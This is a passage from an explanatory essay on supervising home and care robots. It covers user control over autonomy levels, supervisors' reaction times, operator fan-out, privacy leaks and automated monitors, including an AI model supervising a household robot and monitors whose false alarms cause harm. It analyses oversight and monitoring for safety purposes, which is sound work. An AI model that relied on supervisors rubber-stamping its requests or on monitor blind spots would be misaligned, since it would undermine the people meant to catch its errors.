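In the approaches so far, mostly other people decide how closely to supervise the woman's robot. Engineers cap the arm's force, her daughter sorts the jobs into tiers, and the maker counts clean runs. Some researchers who work on disability and assistive robots think the person the robot helps should set the level of supervision, even if an expert would rank the risks differently, because they regard control over one's own body and home as good in itself.

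The case for letting a resident choose how closely to supervise her robot has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form is that she knows things experts don't, such as how stiff her knees are in the morning, so her choices will usually turn out better. Evidence that she judges badly would count against this. The stronger form is that the choice is hers even when it turns out worse, just as she may climb her own stairs against advice. On this view, her bad judgement would be a reason to explain the risks to her, but it wouldn't by itself entitle anyone to overrule her.

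*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, quotes a man with quadriplegia who helped design the robot. For a long time he had let only his mother feed him. He saw using a robot as feeding himself, even though the machine would lift the fork. He expected to have to adapt to it, "but it would be me feeding me, and that would be ...".

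### What lowers the sense of agency

Sense of agency is psychologists' term for the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people at an American university how much of it they would have with four versions of the same household robot. Participants watched a 90-second video of the robot, read a description of each version, and answered six questions about it, such as how predictable the results would be and how responsible they would feel. The table shows the average ratings implied by the study's statistical model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

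| Version | Does the robot act by itself? | Who programs or steers it? | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | No | The user | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | Yes | The user, by demonstration | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Steered by a remote operator | No | A professional elsewhere | 1.4 |

In the model, a robot acting by itself lowers the rating by 0.87 points, and involving a third party lowers it by 2.00. When both apply, the model adds back 0.98 points. Without that correction, the fully autonomous robot would score 0.5, which is off the scale. Averaged over the versions, involving a third party lowers the rating by about 1.5 points and autonomy lowers it by about 0.4, so the third party has a much larger effect.

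These figures are a problem for companies that begin with remote operators. An operator may well make the robot safer, but participants felt no more in control of a robot that a stranger steered than of one that ran on the maker's software. However, for people who said they trusted the third party, the model adds 1.25 points, bringing the operated robot to 2.6, about the same as the one the user had taught.

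Participants then ranked the four versions for eight household tasks. Yang and colleagues dropped two tasks that had confused people and analysed the other six. For watering plants and fetching the post while away from home, most people preferred one of the two versions that act by themselves. Over a third raised worries about security or trust, such as a stranger seeing their parcels. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, people most often wanted to steer the robot themselves, but they disagreed about the second choice. Some wanted a human operator to provide company, and one compared this to hiring a pet sitter. For fetching prescribed medicine after surgery and making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous version last.

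This order broadly matches the one that graded rules would produce, with the loosest rules for the post and the strictest for the pills. Supporters of user control can fairly say that people sort the risks sensibly without an expert. But the study is weak evidence about an 82-year-old, because all 21 participants were between 18 and 34, 18 of them were women, and nearly all had been to college. The sample is also small. For the dog and the board game, 43 percent ranked the robot they had taught above the operated one, but even if the participants had been chosen at random, the true share in such a population could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 66 percent.

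Nobody in the study used a robot either, so participants could choose to steer it without having to do the steering. In three of the six tasks, the one at risk is a mother, a child or a dog. The participant is then in the daughter's position, wanting control over someone else's care. Only the medicine task measures what people want when their own health depends on the robot.

### What disabled users chose

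Steering a robot can be exhausting. One participant in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) had used a robot arm with no autonomy. With that arm, he needed about 45 minutes to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth. The study's robot took a minute and a half.

The robot fed fruit to ten people with impaired mobility. At the lowest level of autonomy, they chose how the fork should spear each piece, at what angle it should arrive, and when. In the other versions, the robot took over one of these three decisions. Neither their ratings nor those of eight more people who watched videos showed a statistically significant difference between the levels. With groups this small, only a large difference would have shown up, so the averages are less informative than what individuals wanted. One participant wanted to give a single command, control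 the robot's speed, and leave everything else to the robot. Another preferred on-call help, with the robot acting autonomously until something went wrong and then asking him what to do.

On average, participants said they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30 percent of the time and failing to deliver it to the mouth about 25 percent of the time. The researchers had staged the errors, and the robot recovered from each after one try, so the figures don't show how people would feel if the fork jabbed them in the cheek.

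People may also judge an error differently when they make it themselves. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) describes a small study in which disabled users preferred to steer an assistive arm by hand, although this took more commands and saved no time. When they steered, their satisfaction barely depended on how well they did, but it dropped sharply when the robot made mistakes in automatic mode. If this holds more widely, the loss L in the approval formula depends partly on whether the person or the robot made the error. However, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites earlier work in which people preferred more help on hard tasks, even though it left them less control.

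Under shared control, the user and the software both shape each movement. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, had 24 wheelchair users try it with a robot arm at a trade fair in Düsseldorf. The software suggested directions for the arm, and the user decided whether to follow them. Everyone managed to fetch an object from a shelf. Participants then rated how much automation they wanted, from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). More people chose 5 than any other number, and nobody favoured the highest levels. They had just spent an hour using a partly automated system, which may have influenced their answers. Still, some found the suggestions hard to follow and asked for plain manual control as well, which the system didn't offer.

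In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, Park, Hoshi and colleagues (2019) tested a feeding robot in the home of Henry Evans, a Californian whom a stroke had left quadriplegic and unable to speak. Over three days in 2017, he used it to feed himself yoghurt more than 130 times. With a head tracker and a single mouse button, he told the robot when to scoop, wipe the spoon or feed him. The robot planned the movements and put the spoon in his mouth. While the arm moved, he could stop it by clicking anywhere on his screen.

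An experimenter with a second stop button was also always present. In a later laboratory study with eight other people, Park and colleagues made the robot's fault detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms, because someone was standing by. The users decided when to eat, but their safety depended partly on another person watching in real time.

Nanavati and colleagues tested something closer to a free choice of level. A friend of the man who had wanted to feed himself, also quadriplegic, ate ten meals at home with their robot over five days. He could let it work alone, pause it and choose what it did next, or steer it himself. In some lighting the robot often misjudged where his face was, and he didn't want a fork near his eyes, so he steered the fork himself as it approached his face. This was tiring until he changed the arm's resting position so that pressing one button moved the fork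 to his mouth. In six of the ten meals, the robot delivered at least 80 percent of the bites by itself. He said it would take him three times as long, but he wouldn't be frustrated.

He didn't want to control everything, and when the researchers offered to let him adjust the robot's map of obstacles, he told them to automate it. This evidence comes from one person, who helped design the robot and co-wrote the paper, and a researcher monitored the software at every meal. Even so, it is the best evidence here for leaving the level to the user, because he changed the level for reasons nobody had foreseen.

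Most of these people had mainly physical impairments, whereas the woman has trouble with memory, which anyone supervising a robot needs. *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes participants closer to her age, four people in their 70s and 80s who watched videos of a robotic cabinet and cart. They often asked for confirmation before a drawer closed or the cart moved, so that nothing would surprise them. But all four wanted the cart to come automatically when their hands were full, and one wanted it to approach as a seat only when asked. Four people's responses to videos are limited evidence, but they suggest that one person may want several levels of supervision in the same afternoon.

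### When the robot warns and the person acts

Some care robots leave the action entirely to the person. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions* explains how this works for Care-O-bot, a mobile assistant robot. Its designers aim for reablement, which means helping people do things themselves instead of doing things for them. If the oven is on, the robot tells the user, and she switches it off. It also reminds her to take her medicine, which she does herself. The robot watches while the person acts, which reverses their usual roles.

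This benefits the woman because she keeps walking to the cupboard and knowing where things are, and the robot can't pick up the wrong box. But the walk is itself a risk for someone with poor balance.

Menon recognises that people ignore a robot or switch it off when it interrupts too often, which makes its warnings useless. The guidance therefore suggests that when the user is losing patience, the robot should drop or delay minor reminders, such as offers of a drink, so that she will still listen to the warning about the oven. It doesn't discuss users who listen to a reminder and agree to act on it, but then forget.

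Suppose the robot tells the woman that the hob is on. She thanks it and sets off for the kitchen, but stops to read the post on the way. A robot that counted her thanks as success would record a safe evening, so it has to check the hob. It can then warn her again if the hob is still on. If she acts on 70 percent of warnings, and her response to each is independent of the others, the hob will still be on after three warnings only 2.7 percent of the time. But her lapses probably cluster. If she is too confused to act on any warning one evening in ten, repetition can't bring the failure rate below 10 percent. She may also insist that she never turned the hob on.

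Repeating a reminder to take pills is dangerous, because she may take the tablets, forget, and take them again. Reablement is suitable for her only where something else protects her when she forgets a warning, such as a timer that cuts the power to the hob or a dispenser that releases the evening dose only once. With those in place, she can do most of the work herself at little risk.

### When her judgement varies

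On most mornings, the woman can probably weigh up a choice about her robot as well as her daughter can, but at nine in the evening she may lose track of the options. Mental capacity, the ability to understand, remember and weigh what a decision requires, can come and go like this. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity depends on the particular decision and the time, and an unwise choice isn't proof that someone lacks it. A single judgement about the woman's capacity would be too crude, and so would a single autonomy level for her robot.

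She could decide in the morning how the robot should behave in the evening. With the carer there, she might settle that from six o'clock the robot asks her daughter about the pills but still brings tea without checking with anyone else. If she wants it to ask more often that evening, it could start at once. It could also go away as soon as she tells it to, unless she is leaning on it. If she wants it to ask less often, the change could wait until she confirms it the next morning. This will annoy her on evenings when her mind is clear, but it delays the change by only a night.

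Leaving the level to the person who lives with the robot is hardest when she refuses in the evening what she arranged in the morning. If she won't take her pills, the robot should put them down and tell her daughter. It shouldn't follow her around the house with them, let alone press them on her. Somebody also has to decide when she is confused. The robot could test her memory in conversation, but then it would be supervising her, and she might come to dread its questions. Going by a fixed hour is cruder, but she can understand it and object to it.

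Safer equipment reduces the added risk of letting the woman decide for herself. With the invented figures for the pills, the expected harm that remains each evening is €10 if the daughter approves them and €35 if the woman does, a difference of €25. The locked dispenser lowers these figures to €0.10 and €0.35, and few people would take the decision away from her to prevent €0.25 of expected harm.

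### A daughter who wants more supervision

Suppose the daughter wants to watch live through the robot's camera and approve each trip to the cupboard on her phone, but her mother wants neither. Yang and colleagues use the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for a robot that acts for the user's supposed benefit when she may not know the aim or agree with it. Disability researchers would criticize the daughter in much the same way. She can count falls and wrong tablets, but that count doesn't include how it feels never to be alone in one's own kitchen. Older people who feel more in control also tend to be healthier, although this may be partly because good health gives people more control.

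The duty-of-care objection is that people who look after someone have obligations, beyond their legal ones, which that person can't cancel by changing a setting. If the carer says nothing when she knows the robot mixes up the boxes, she has failed the woman, whatever the app allows. The woman's choice may also be poorly informed, since even makers don't know how often their robots make dangerous mistakes. And she may refuse help mainly because she doesn't want to be a burden.

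Duty of care gives the daughter good reason to tell her mother about the mixed-up boxes, press for a dispenser, and ask again next month, but much less reason to override her mother's clear answer about a risk that falls on her mother alone. If her mother can't understand the decision, the daughter has to make it for her. She should then go by what her mother would have chosen, which may be quite different from what would ease the daughter's own worry.

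The woman's authority has limits too, because most supervision takes somebody else's time. She can't oblige her daughter to answer the phone at nine every evening. The man who fed himself at home accepted this. He said that his carers would feed him if the robot took too long to set up, and that this would be reasonable. *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems* (Bhattacharjee, 2019) draws on work with residents and caregivers in an assisted-living community and treats robot feeding as a service that involves all of them. On that view, the household works out the level of supervision together, though the woman should still have the last word on what happens to her own body.

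The person who lives with the robot may never open its settings. The maker's defaults would then determine how closely people supervise it, and the level would not really be the user's choice. It would be better for the carer to go through four or five plain questions with the user when the robot arrives and again every few months, and to let the user watch the robot do each job with closer and with looser supervision before answering.

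### People who never agreed

The woman can accept a risk to herself, but not on behalf of her grandson or the carer. If she lets the robot move faster because she finds it slow, it also moves faster when her grandson runs into the hallway. She should therefore be able to choose the level of supervision, but not set it below a minimum that protects everyone else. The limits on speed and force already provide most of that protection. Visitors also need to be able to stop the robot without her app and tell it to keep its distance from them.

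In a care home, residents who want different levels of supervision may share a robot in the lounge. The home could have the robot follow the strictest preference of anyone present. But if one resident in five wants it to ask before every approach, and ten randomly chosen residents are in the lounge, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of them does. The robot would nearly always be on its strictest setting, so a resident who depends on it to reach her drink would have to give permission each time, even if she would rather not be asked.

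It would be fairer for the robot to follow each resident's own preference. It could bring one resident her drink unasked, but wait for permission before approaching the man beside her. To do this, it has to recognise each resident, which means more cameras and records for people who may have wanted less of the robot. Coloured wristbands would need less data, but a resident with dementia may take hers off. Some corners of the lounge should probably be closed to the robot, so that a person who wants nothing to do with it can sit there without having to tell it anything.

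## Can a supervisor catch the error in time?

The woman can choose a supervisor, but that protects her only if the supervisor can prevent mistakes. Approval rules, on-call help and a supervised start also assume that the supervisor will catch some share of the errors. The approval example assumed that the daughter caught 80 percent of errors with the pills and 10 percent of errors when the robot steadied her mother, but both figures were invented.

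To catch an error, a supervisor needs a working connection to the robot, and she has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to do, and do it before the harm happens. If each of these four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, she catches only 66 percent of errors (0.9⁴). A single weak step can also be enough to make supervision fail. When a robot is steadying a person, for example, the supervisor doesn't have enough time to act.

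### Reaction time and network delay

Even people standing beside a robot can be slow to react to its errors. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter watching. It served 49 people and made 43 errors, some of them planned, such as leaving out the coffee capsule. Customers visibly reacted to 42 of them, but on average they took 18.8 seconds after the error first became noticeable. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so most people were probably faster than the average and a few were much slower.

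Stiber and colleagues counted a smile or a remark to a friend as a reaction, so the 42 reactions out of 43 do not show how often a supervisor would catch an error in time. People physically helped the robot after 44 percent of errors, and some made things worse because the robot couldn't recognise their help. They were also waiting for coffee they had ordered, so they had more reason to watch than the daughter has.

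People can react much faster in a laboratory. In a small test in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five people reacted, on average, almost exactly when the error began, because they sometimes anticipated it. They probably had little else to watch, so this is close to the best a supervisor could do.

A remote operator may be doing something else when trouble starts. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports a study of people who took over a self-driving 40-tonne truck from a workstation. A reading task slowed their reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds and their decisions by 4.2 seconds. A home robot moves more slowly than a truck, so the delay would matter less for most jobs. But the daughter has a phone in her bag instead of a workstation. A 5.3-second delay is also too long when someone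 is falling, and it would add 11 metres to the separation distance in the earlier example.

Network delay adds to the reaction time and makes steering harder. Muszynski, Stückler and Behnke, in *Adjustable Autonomy for Mobile Teleoperation of Personal Service Robots*, describe earlier research in which direct control of a moving robot worked best without delay but got sharply worse with it, while the performance of more autonomous robots declined less. Their household robot drives at up to 0.6 metres per second, so with a half-second delay it could travel up to 30 centimetres before the operator's correction reached it.

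One remedy is to give the operator fewer movements to control. In *Mobile Teleoperation Interfaces for Domestic Service Robots*, Schwarz, Stückler and Behnke let a user tap a drink in the camera picture and leave the grasping to the robot. Fewer images and commands then have to cross the network, so a slow connection causes fewer problems. On this evidence, a remote operator is better suited to choosing the pill box than to guiding the gripper that picks it up.

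### Watching when nothing happens

Much of the research on long, uneventful watching comes from driving. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people in a simulator watched for hazards while the car drove itself, and they missed more as time went on. Watching a household robot is similar because problems are rare and unpredictable. But a driver watches the road continuously, while the daughter might watch for two minutes at a time, so she may stop opening the app rather than miss problems while watching. Three of the seven people who returned to the coffee robot stopped paying it much attention, for example by looking at their phones or walking away while it worked.

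Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured how long problems went unnoticed. Twelve people, most of them with flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. A drone that needed help waited an average of 35 seconds if the operator was busy with another one, and 264 seconds if the operator was free but hadn't noticed the problem. These unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

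The simulation ran several times faster than real time, and only three people used each version of the software, so the 264 seconds can't be applied to a kitchen. But the result suggests that a maker shouldn't judge its operators only by how busy they are.

Giving supervisors a little more work can help. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched between three and nine simulated self-driving cars. They only had to spot cars that might need help and pass them to another operator. They understood the situation best with five cars. With three, they tended to micromanage and often passed on cars that didn't need help. A daughter who watches one robot bring her mother tea may therefore be a worse supervisor than a professional who watches five robots, although the professional knows much less about her mother.

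### Trusting a robot that is usually right

If the robot proposes the wrong pill box on 1 percent of evenings, the daughter could approve every proposal without looking and be right 99 percent of the time. Her trust in the robot is reasonable on any given evening, but it makes her less likely to notice a mistake.

A better robot can therefore lead to more harm. Suppose the robot gets the box wrong on 1 percent of evenings and the daughter catches 80 percent of those errors. She misses one on 0.2 percent of evenings. If an update halves the robot's errors, but she relaxes and catches only half of those that remain, she misses one on 0.25 percent of evenings. These numbers are invented, and her attention may not fall so far, but a maker can't assume that people will catch the same share of errors as the robot improves.

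Operators using the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's software had less routine work but still overlooked problems. This version armed and fired the drones' weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, much like level 6 on the ten-level scale. Delays from overlooking problems cut the estimated number of drones one person could handle by 36 percent.

People can also start approving requests out of habit, which Bengio and colleagues report happening at AI companies. Those reports concern software, where a request may interrupt someone many times an hour, so they apply more to requests about ten mugs a day than to a request about one pill round.

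The refusal rate, which IMDA suggests tracking, is a poor way to detect people who approve requests without reading them when the robot rarely makes mistakes. If 1 percent of its requests are wrong, a daughter who checks every request perfectly has about a 60 percent chance of finding nothing to refuse in 50 requests, and her record would then look the same as that of someone who never reads them. Very quick answers are better evidence, but a slow answer may only mean that she was away from her phone.

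### How many robots one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can handle with on-call help:

fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

If each robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, an operator can help five others while the first one works, so she can handle six in total.

The original formula, in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, divides the time a robot stays active by the time a person spends on it, without adding 1. The answer is again six if the robot keeps working while the operator helps it, because it is then active for 12 minutes per cycle, and five if it stands still.

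Both inputs, the time an intervention takes and the time a robot can be left alone, are easy to get wrong. Olsen and Wood break an intervention into choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, solving the problem and giving the command. Tapping the right pill box may take three seconds, but the operator first has to work out whose kitchen she is looking at and which tablets belong there. In the drone experiment, people took an average of 82 seconds from selecting a drone to sending it a solution. Estimates of how long a robot can be left alone are often too high. Olsen and Wood overestimated it when they relied on how long simulated robots could run unaided, because people stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust the robot.

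Even with the right inputs, six robots is realistic only if they need help one at a time. If they call for help at random times, some will call while the operator is busy. The table uses a standard queueing model in which robots work alone for an average of 10 minutes, each call takes an average of 2 minutes, and both times vary randomly.

| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Calls that find her busy | Average wait before she starts |
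|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 17% | 20 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 1.3 minutes |
| 5 | 72% | 60% | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 72% | 2.8 minutes |

With six robots, almost three in four calls have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, four robots would be a safer limit than six.

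Calls from homes also tend to arrive at the same time. If all six robots call about evening pills at nine o'clock, the last household waits ten minutes. A faulty software update could cause the same backlog at any hour. A ten-minute wait is usually tolerable for pills, but not for a woman who needs the robot's arm to get up. An operator with five households in the queue will be tempted to approve requests faster.

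Cummings and Mitchell correct the formula by adding the waiting time to the time for each intervention. With three minutes of waiting per intervention, the example becomes 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1, or three robots. In their experiment, this correction lowered the estimates by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. They still describe the result as an upper limit.

The formula is more useful for planning a trial than for setting staff levels. *FleetScape* (2026) used it to estimate that one pilot could handle about 10 inspection drones, then tested pilots with 5, 10 and 15. Software can also help an operator decide which robot to help first, although if two people need help at once, one still has to wait. *Scaled Autonomy* (2019) learned users' priorities from easy situations with few robots, then used those priorities to pick the robot that most needed help when there were many. It helped users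 in a simulated navigation task with 12 participants.

None of these experiments measured how many harmful errors the supervisor of a home robot prevents. Care staff might do better than a remote operator because they are in the building and know the residents. But they also have other work, and a carer who is washing one resident can't leave him to free a robot in the lounge. To calculate how often staff catch errors in time, a care home would have to record every harmful error or near miss, whether anyone noticed it in time, and whether they prevented the harm. Counting staff hours and false alarms would only show how much work supervision takes.

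### When the link itself fails

In August 2026, a humanoid robot fell onto its back during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference in Beijing and thrashed its arms and legs while several engineers struggled to restrain it and switch it off. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026), its remote-control connection had reportedly failed, though that may not be the true cause. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) also reports the incident, based on a video by the news site Cnwest.

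Whatever the cause, the operators were in the same room and still couldn't stop the robot quickly. An operator in another city couldn't have reached it, and an 82-year-old woman couldn't hold it down. Mala Bhargava, a columnist for Mint, wants home robots to have a physical switch that cuts power to the motors and doesn't depend on Wi-Fi, an app or a voice command. The switch would help a carer in the room, but it would help the woman much less if the robot had fallen on her or she couldn't reach the switch.

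The robot therefore has to respond to a lost connection by itself. Commonly, the operator's computer sends a regular signal, perhaps several times a second. If a few signals in a row fail to arrive, the robot slows down, puts down what it is carrying and stops. Muszynski and colleagues kept obstacle avoidance on the robot itself so that direct control would remain safe if communication failed. They also gave the user a button to turn off obstacle avoidance and take full control, which removes that protection.

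A connection that works 99.5 percent of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. Outages at random times would barely lower the catch rate, but a power cut can turn off the router and the lights together, so the daughter may lose her view of the house when her mother is most likely to trip.

### Asking before the robot moves

If the robot asks for approval before it starts moving, most of the time pressure is gone. When it shows the daughter the pill box it has chosen while the box is still on the shelf, it makes little difference whether she answers in 2 seconds or 20. Her chance of catching a mistake then depends mainly on how closely she pays attention. The robot could also use predictions to decide when to ask. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to estimate the risk of failure from a movement the robot has planned but not yet carried out.

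Asking first still can't catch errors that begin during the movement, but some checks and decisions can be made earlier. The robot could check its battery and brakes while the woman is still seated, and the daughter could decide in the afternoon whether it should steady her at all that evening.

### Fewer and better-timed requests

Fewer requests won't necessarily make the daughter more careful, since the people who watched only three cars intervened too often. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, a follow-up to that research, showed supervisors how long a car had been standing still and alerted them after 10 seconds. The alert reduced unnecessary interventions. When someone blocks the hallway, a home robot could similarly wait a few seconds before asking an operator for help, since most people will walk on.

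The best time to ask also depends on the supervisor. The daughter may read a pill request carefully at half past eight but approve it without reading it at nine, when she is putting her children to bed. If the tablets can safely be taken half an hour early or late, the robot could ask when she usually reads requests carefully.

### Rehearsed failures

A household can measure the daughter's attention by planting mistakes. Once a fortnight, the app could show her the morning box instead of the evening one. If she approved it, the app would block the action and tell her she had missed a mistake. The robot itself gets about 1 proposal in 100 wrong. With the planted mistakes, about 1 in 12 would be wrong, so she would have more reason to look.

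Measuring her catch rate this way is slow, because thirty planted mistakes would take about 14 months. If she caught 24 of them, her estimated catch rate would be 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 92 percent. A company with many operators could get a better estimate of the average operator's catch rate within weeks. The planted mistakes would also have to resemble real ones. A picture of an empty plate in place of a pill box would test whether she opens the request but not whether she reads the label.

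Operators can also practise taking over a stuck robot, which should shorten the time they need to understand an unfamiliar room.

### Automated monitors

A program can monitor every pill round without lapses in attention. *OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks which objects a robot's movement model is attending to. In tests with four models and reworded instructions, the monitor stopped 87 to 100 percent of failing attempts and 3 to 5 percent of successful ones.

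Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the robot brings the wrong box in 10 of 1,000 pill rounds, and the monitor stops 90 percent of these errors and 4 percent of the correct rounds. It raises about 49 alarms, of which about 40 are false. The daughter would still be much better off than with ordinary approval, because she would get a call about every three weeks instead of every evening, and almost one in five would concern a real mistake.

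The monitor may fail in the same situations as the robot. *OGAM* mostly missed attempts in which the robot attended to the right object but fumbled it. If grease on the camera lens makes the robot misread a pill box, a monitor or remote operator using the same camera could misread it too.

If the robot makes an error in 1 percent of rounds and the monitor independently misses 10 percent of those errors, 0.1 percent of rounds go wrong unnoticed. If the monitor makes the same mistake as the robot in half of those cases and misses 10 percent of the rest, the figure rises to 0.55 percent. A maker can reduce this overlap by having the monitor check the box differently, for example with a barcode reader or a scale.

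Detecting an error is also easier than fixing it. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervise a simulated household robot. The model checked the camera images, by default after every eight seconds of movement, and could reword the robot's instruction or briefly take over its arm. It was meant to catch mistakes such as turning the wrong burner knob. Over 200 scenes, the robot's success rate rose from 57.5 to 70.5 percent. With the supervisor, the robot succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes where it had failed alone, but it failed in 11 of the 115 where it had succeeded alone. In a separate check of failed skill attempts, 22 of 35 still didn't reach their goal after the supervisor stepped in.

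The supervisor turned about 44 percent of failures into successes and about 10 percent of successes into failures. If those rates stayed the same, it would do more harm than good once the robot could complete more than about 82 percent of tasks alone. At 90 percent, it would reduce the success rate to about 86 percent. The rates would probably change with a better robot, so a maker should test the supervisor again after each improvement.

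*RESCUE* (2026) tested this problem more generally by returning robots to the same moment and comparing what happened with and without an intervention. Over more than 128,000 such comparisons, it found that monitors with good detection scores could still do more harm than good once false alarms, timing and the downsides of intervening were included. When the woman is leaning on the robot's arm, a false alarm that stops the robot could make her fall.

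## What supervision costs in privacy and dignity

A supervisor usually has to see what the robot sees, and in a home that can do harm even when the robot makes no mistakes. Safety and privacy conflict most in intimate care. Washing, dressing and using the toilet carry a serious risk of falls because they involve wet floors, awkward movements and poor balance, but they are also when people least want to be seen. If a household based supervision only on physical risk, a remote operator would watch a resident use the toilet, even if the robot was left to bring her tea unsupervised.

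She would lose some privacy on every visit, although a fall is rare. The approval formula can include this loss. If v is the harm to her from being seen, supervision is worthwhile only when

p × L × c > k + v

Using the earlier invented figures, a supervisor prevents €15 of harm each time the robot steadies the woman, and the interruption costs €0.50. If she would pay more than €14.50 to keep a watcher out of the bathroom, watching does more harm than good. For the pills, approval prevents €40 of harm, and a picture of a box on a shelf reveals much less about her. Any price on dignity is crude, but leaving v out of the formula treats the loss of dignity as costing nothing.

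Supervision can lead to more falls. In the same example, the expected harm from falls was €150 if the robot steadied her without a supervisor, €135 with one, and €300 if she stood up unaided. If she disliked being watched so much that she refused the robot's arm more than about one time in eleven, the supervisor would increase the expected harm. She might also wash less often, or drink less to avoid needing the toilet.

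Some evidence suggests that older people behave differently when a robot may be watching. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) cites research in which older adults changed their behaviour because they felt watched by a telepresence robot, which moves around the home and lets a remote person see and speak through it. *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (Butler, Huang and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which older adults did less to protect their privacy around a human-like robot than around a camera. They may have felt more at ease with the robot, or forgotten more easily that it had a camera. The second explanation would be worrying for a woman with memory loss, who could undress in front of the robot without remembering that her daughter can log in. This research gives little guidance on washing or toileting, where people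 would probably object more strongly to being watched.

### Sensitive data as a consequence of its own

A robot in a home collects data on faces, speech, letters, medicines, routines and the layout of the house. Some of this data is harmless until somebody combines it. A floor plan by itself is of little use to a burglar, but it becomes more useful with a record showing that the carer leaves at ten and that an 82-year-old is then alone until the next morning. The labels on her medicines reveal her illnesses.

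Losing control of such data is a different kind of harm from an injury. Nobody can reliably get a picture back once other people have copies, and the woman can't replace her face or medical history the way a bank can replace a card number. The harm may also come years after the recording. The robot's safety system doesn't protect against it, because the arm can stay within every speed and force limit while the camera records a bank statement, and a protective stop doesn't delete an image that has already left the house.

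More supervision can increase the risk that someone shares a picture. A second person who checks the pills will probably catch some errors the first one missed, but could also share a picture. If each of 50 operators and other staff had a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing one in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 5 percent.

The post is the clearest example of how supervision can expose a household's private information. Letters carry names, diagnoses, debts and account numbers, and the robot has to read at least the envelope to sort them. In a survey of 50 people by Butler and colleagues, respondents worried more about a remote operator seeing bank statements than seeing jewellery. One 29-year-old said she hadn't thought of credit cards or mail as private until the survey asked about them. People may therefore agree to a robot that sorts their post without realising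 how much they are revealing.

How long the robot keeps its pictures greatly affects privacy. If the daughter reviews photographs of the post on Thursday evening and the recycling goes on Friday, the photographs are hardly any use for catching mistakes after that, so deleting them weekly would barely reduce the number she catches. With three letters a day, a robot that deletes photographs after a week holds 21 at a time. One that keeps them for five years holds about 5,500, and an intruder could copy them all at once.

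### The pictures from the test vacuums

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner took pictures in testers' homes. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared* (2022) reports that the images went to Scale AI, which contracts workers around the world to label AI training data. Workers in Venezuela then shared some of the images in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) counts at least 15 shared images, including pictures of a child and of a woman on the toilet. Its reporters think others probably leaked too. The public didn't learn of the leak until December 2022.

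The testers had agreed to send recordings to iRobot, but Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* says it isn't clear whether they knew that people could watch the recordings and take screenshots. According to SMARTmania, iRobot and the labelling company both called the sharing of the pictures a breach of contract, but by then the pictures were no longer private.

The workers who shared the images weren't supervising the vacuums, but footage from supervision could leak in the same way if a company also uses it to train AI. Tau Robotics trains its AI on the video its cleaning humanoids record, and 1X trains NEO on its operators' sessions. Ken Goldberg told CBS News that the humanoids' cameras could capture receipts and bills. Tau's chief executive replied that the company has "full control" over its data because it owns the cameras, network and computers. Owning the equipment lets Tau avoid some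 outside contractors, but its own operators still look into people's homes through VR goggles.

Defenders of remote operators argue, according to BGR, that people already give up privacy when they let in a cleaner or an electrician. This is partly right, since a cleaner can also read a letter left on the table. But customers know who their cleaner is, and she doesn't normally leave with a video of every room. Butler and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about a remote operator because he is anonymous and far away.

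### Intruders, and the American restrictions

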